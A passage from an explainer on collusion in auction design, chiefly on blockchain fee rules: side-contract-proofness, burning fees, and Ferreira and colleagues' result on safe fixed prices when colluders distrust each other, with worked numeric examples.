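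This result is worse for the seller than Pavlov's, in which the seller of the same painting lost nothing to collusion. Pavlov's rule works because bidders who already know they value the painting highly refuse the deal. Wu's bidders agree in advance, when each is equally likely to have a high or low value next time, so none has a reason to hold out. If Wu's bidders bought under Pavlov's rule only when the painting was worth more than its price of 5/9, the seller's average revenue would fall to 0.384. Che and Kim's fixed-total design similarly depends on when the group forms.

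### Fees on a blockchain

Blockchains are a hard case for a designer because the person running the auction can join the coalition. A blockchain is a public ledger that grows one block of transactions at a time, and users bid for the limited space in each block. The chain's rules determine who gets space, what they pay, and how much of the payment is burned (destroyed) rather than given to the block producer, who assembles the block. But the producer sees the bids first and can leave some out or add fake ones. The producer and users can also write a program on the blockchain that makes side payments automatically, so they may not need to trust each other to pay.

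Researchers have proposed several conditions for a safe fee rule. The rule should be strategy-proof for users, and the producer shouldn't be able to gain by omitting or inventing bids. Two further conditions deal with collusion.

- A rule is proof against off-chain agreements if the producer and the users can't raise their joint payoff by making a deal outside the protocol. Tim Roughgarden introduced this condition.
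- A rule is *c*-side-contract-proof if no coalition of the producer and up to *c* users can raise its total payoff by departing from the rules. Hao Chung and Elaine Shi introduced this one. It is stricter, because such a coalition may gain at the expense of other users.

Ferreira and colleagues report that Roughgarden asked whether any rule could be safe from users, the producer and off-chain agreements all at once, and that two 2024 papers showed none can. Chung and Shi proved that a strategy-proof rule that withstands collusion between the producer and a single user gives the producer no revenue. When space is limited, the only such rule is one that never includes a transaction.

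A producer who keeps part of the price can use it to fund secret refunds. Suppose a block has one space and one user, and the protocol charges 10, burns 4 and gives the producer 6. If the user values the space at 7, they won't pay 10. But that value is 3 more than the amount burned, so the user and producer can gain 3 between them if the transaction gets in. The user pays 10, and the producer secretly refunds between 3 and 6. Only burning the entire price prevents every such deal, as Gafni found for unlimited space.

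Even burning a fixed price fails when two users compete for the same space. Suppose the protocol charges 4 and burns it all, and two users value the space at 20 and 5. If the protocol picks the user at 5, the user at 20 can pay the producer to leave that transaction out. The protocol could instead choose the higher bidder and charge the runner-up's bid of 5. If the producer keeps the amount above 4, the producer can raise the price with a fake bid of 19. If the protocol burns that amount too, the producer and the winner can save money by leaving out the runner-up's bid.

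### When the colluders don't trust each other

Ferreira and colleagues' weaker test counts only deals that are proof against cheating and benefit each member on average. Under this test, the producer has to offer the refund of 3 to every user who values the space at 7 or more, not just to those who value it at 7, so the deal amounts to cutting the price from 10 to 7.

Whether the producer wants to do this depends on demand. Suppose the user's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, and the protocol burns 4.

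| Price the user ends up paying | Chance of a sale | Producer's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65% | 1.95 |
| 10 | 50% | 3.00 |
| 12 | 40% | 3.20 |
| 14 | 30% | 3.00 |

If the protocol's price is 10, a cut to 7 costs the producer money on average, so the two sides make no deal. If the price is 14, both sides prefer 12, so they collude. Ferreira and colleagues prove that for a large class of distributions, including this one, the safe rules are exactly those with a constant burn and a fixed price between the amount burned and the producer's favourite price. In the example, any price from 4 to 12 is safe, so the producer can earn something after all.

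The protocol can avoid burning the entire price mainly because the producer is reluctant to cut it. If a deal only had to be proof against cheating and didn't have to benefit each side on average, the protocol would again have to burn the entire price. The range of safe prices can also have gaps. In one example with a more irregular distribution of values, prices up to about 0.38 and between about 0.66 and 0.85 are safe, but at prices between about 0.38 and 0.66, the producer and the user would agree to drop to 0.38.

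Distrust can also protect the protocol when several users collude. Suppose the protocol charges and burns a fixed price of 10, and the producer offers to hold a private second-price auction among the users who accept, so that the space goes to the one who values it most. If only one user accepts, with a value of 20, the producer can invent a rival who bids 15 and collect an extra 5. Users who foresee this have a reason to refuse the offer.

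This protection is weakest when the producer also trades. Ferreira and colleagues say that complete trust is a good model of a producer who submits its own transactions, since it can't cheat itself, while their weaker threat suits a producer who only assembles blocks. Their theorem covers one user and one space, so it doesn't settle which rules are safe when users who distrust the producer compete for the same block.
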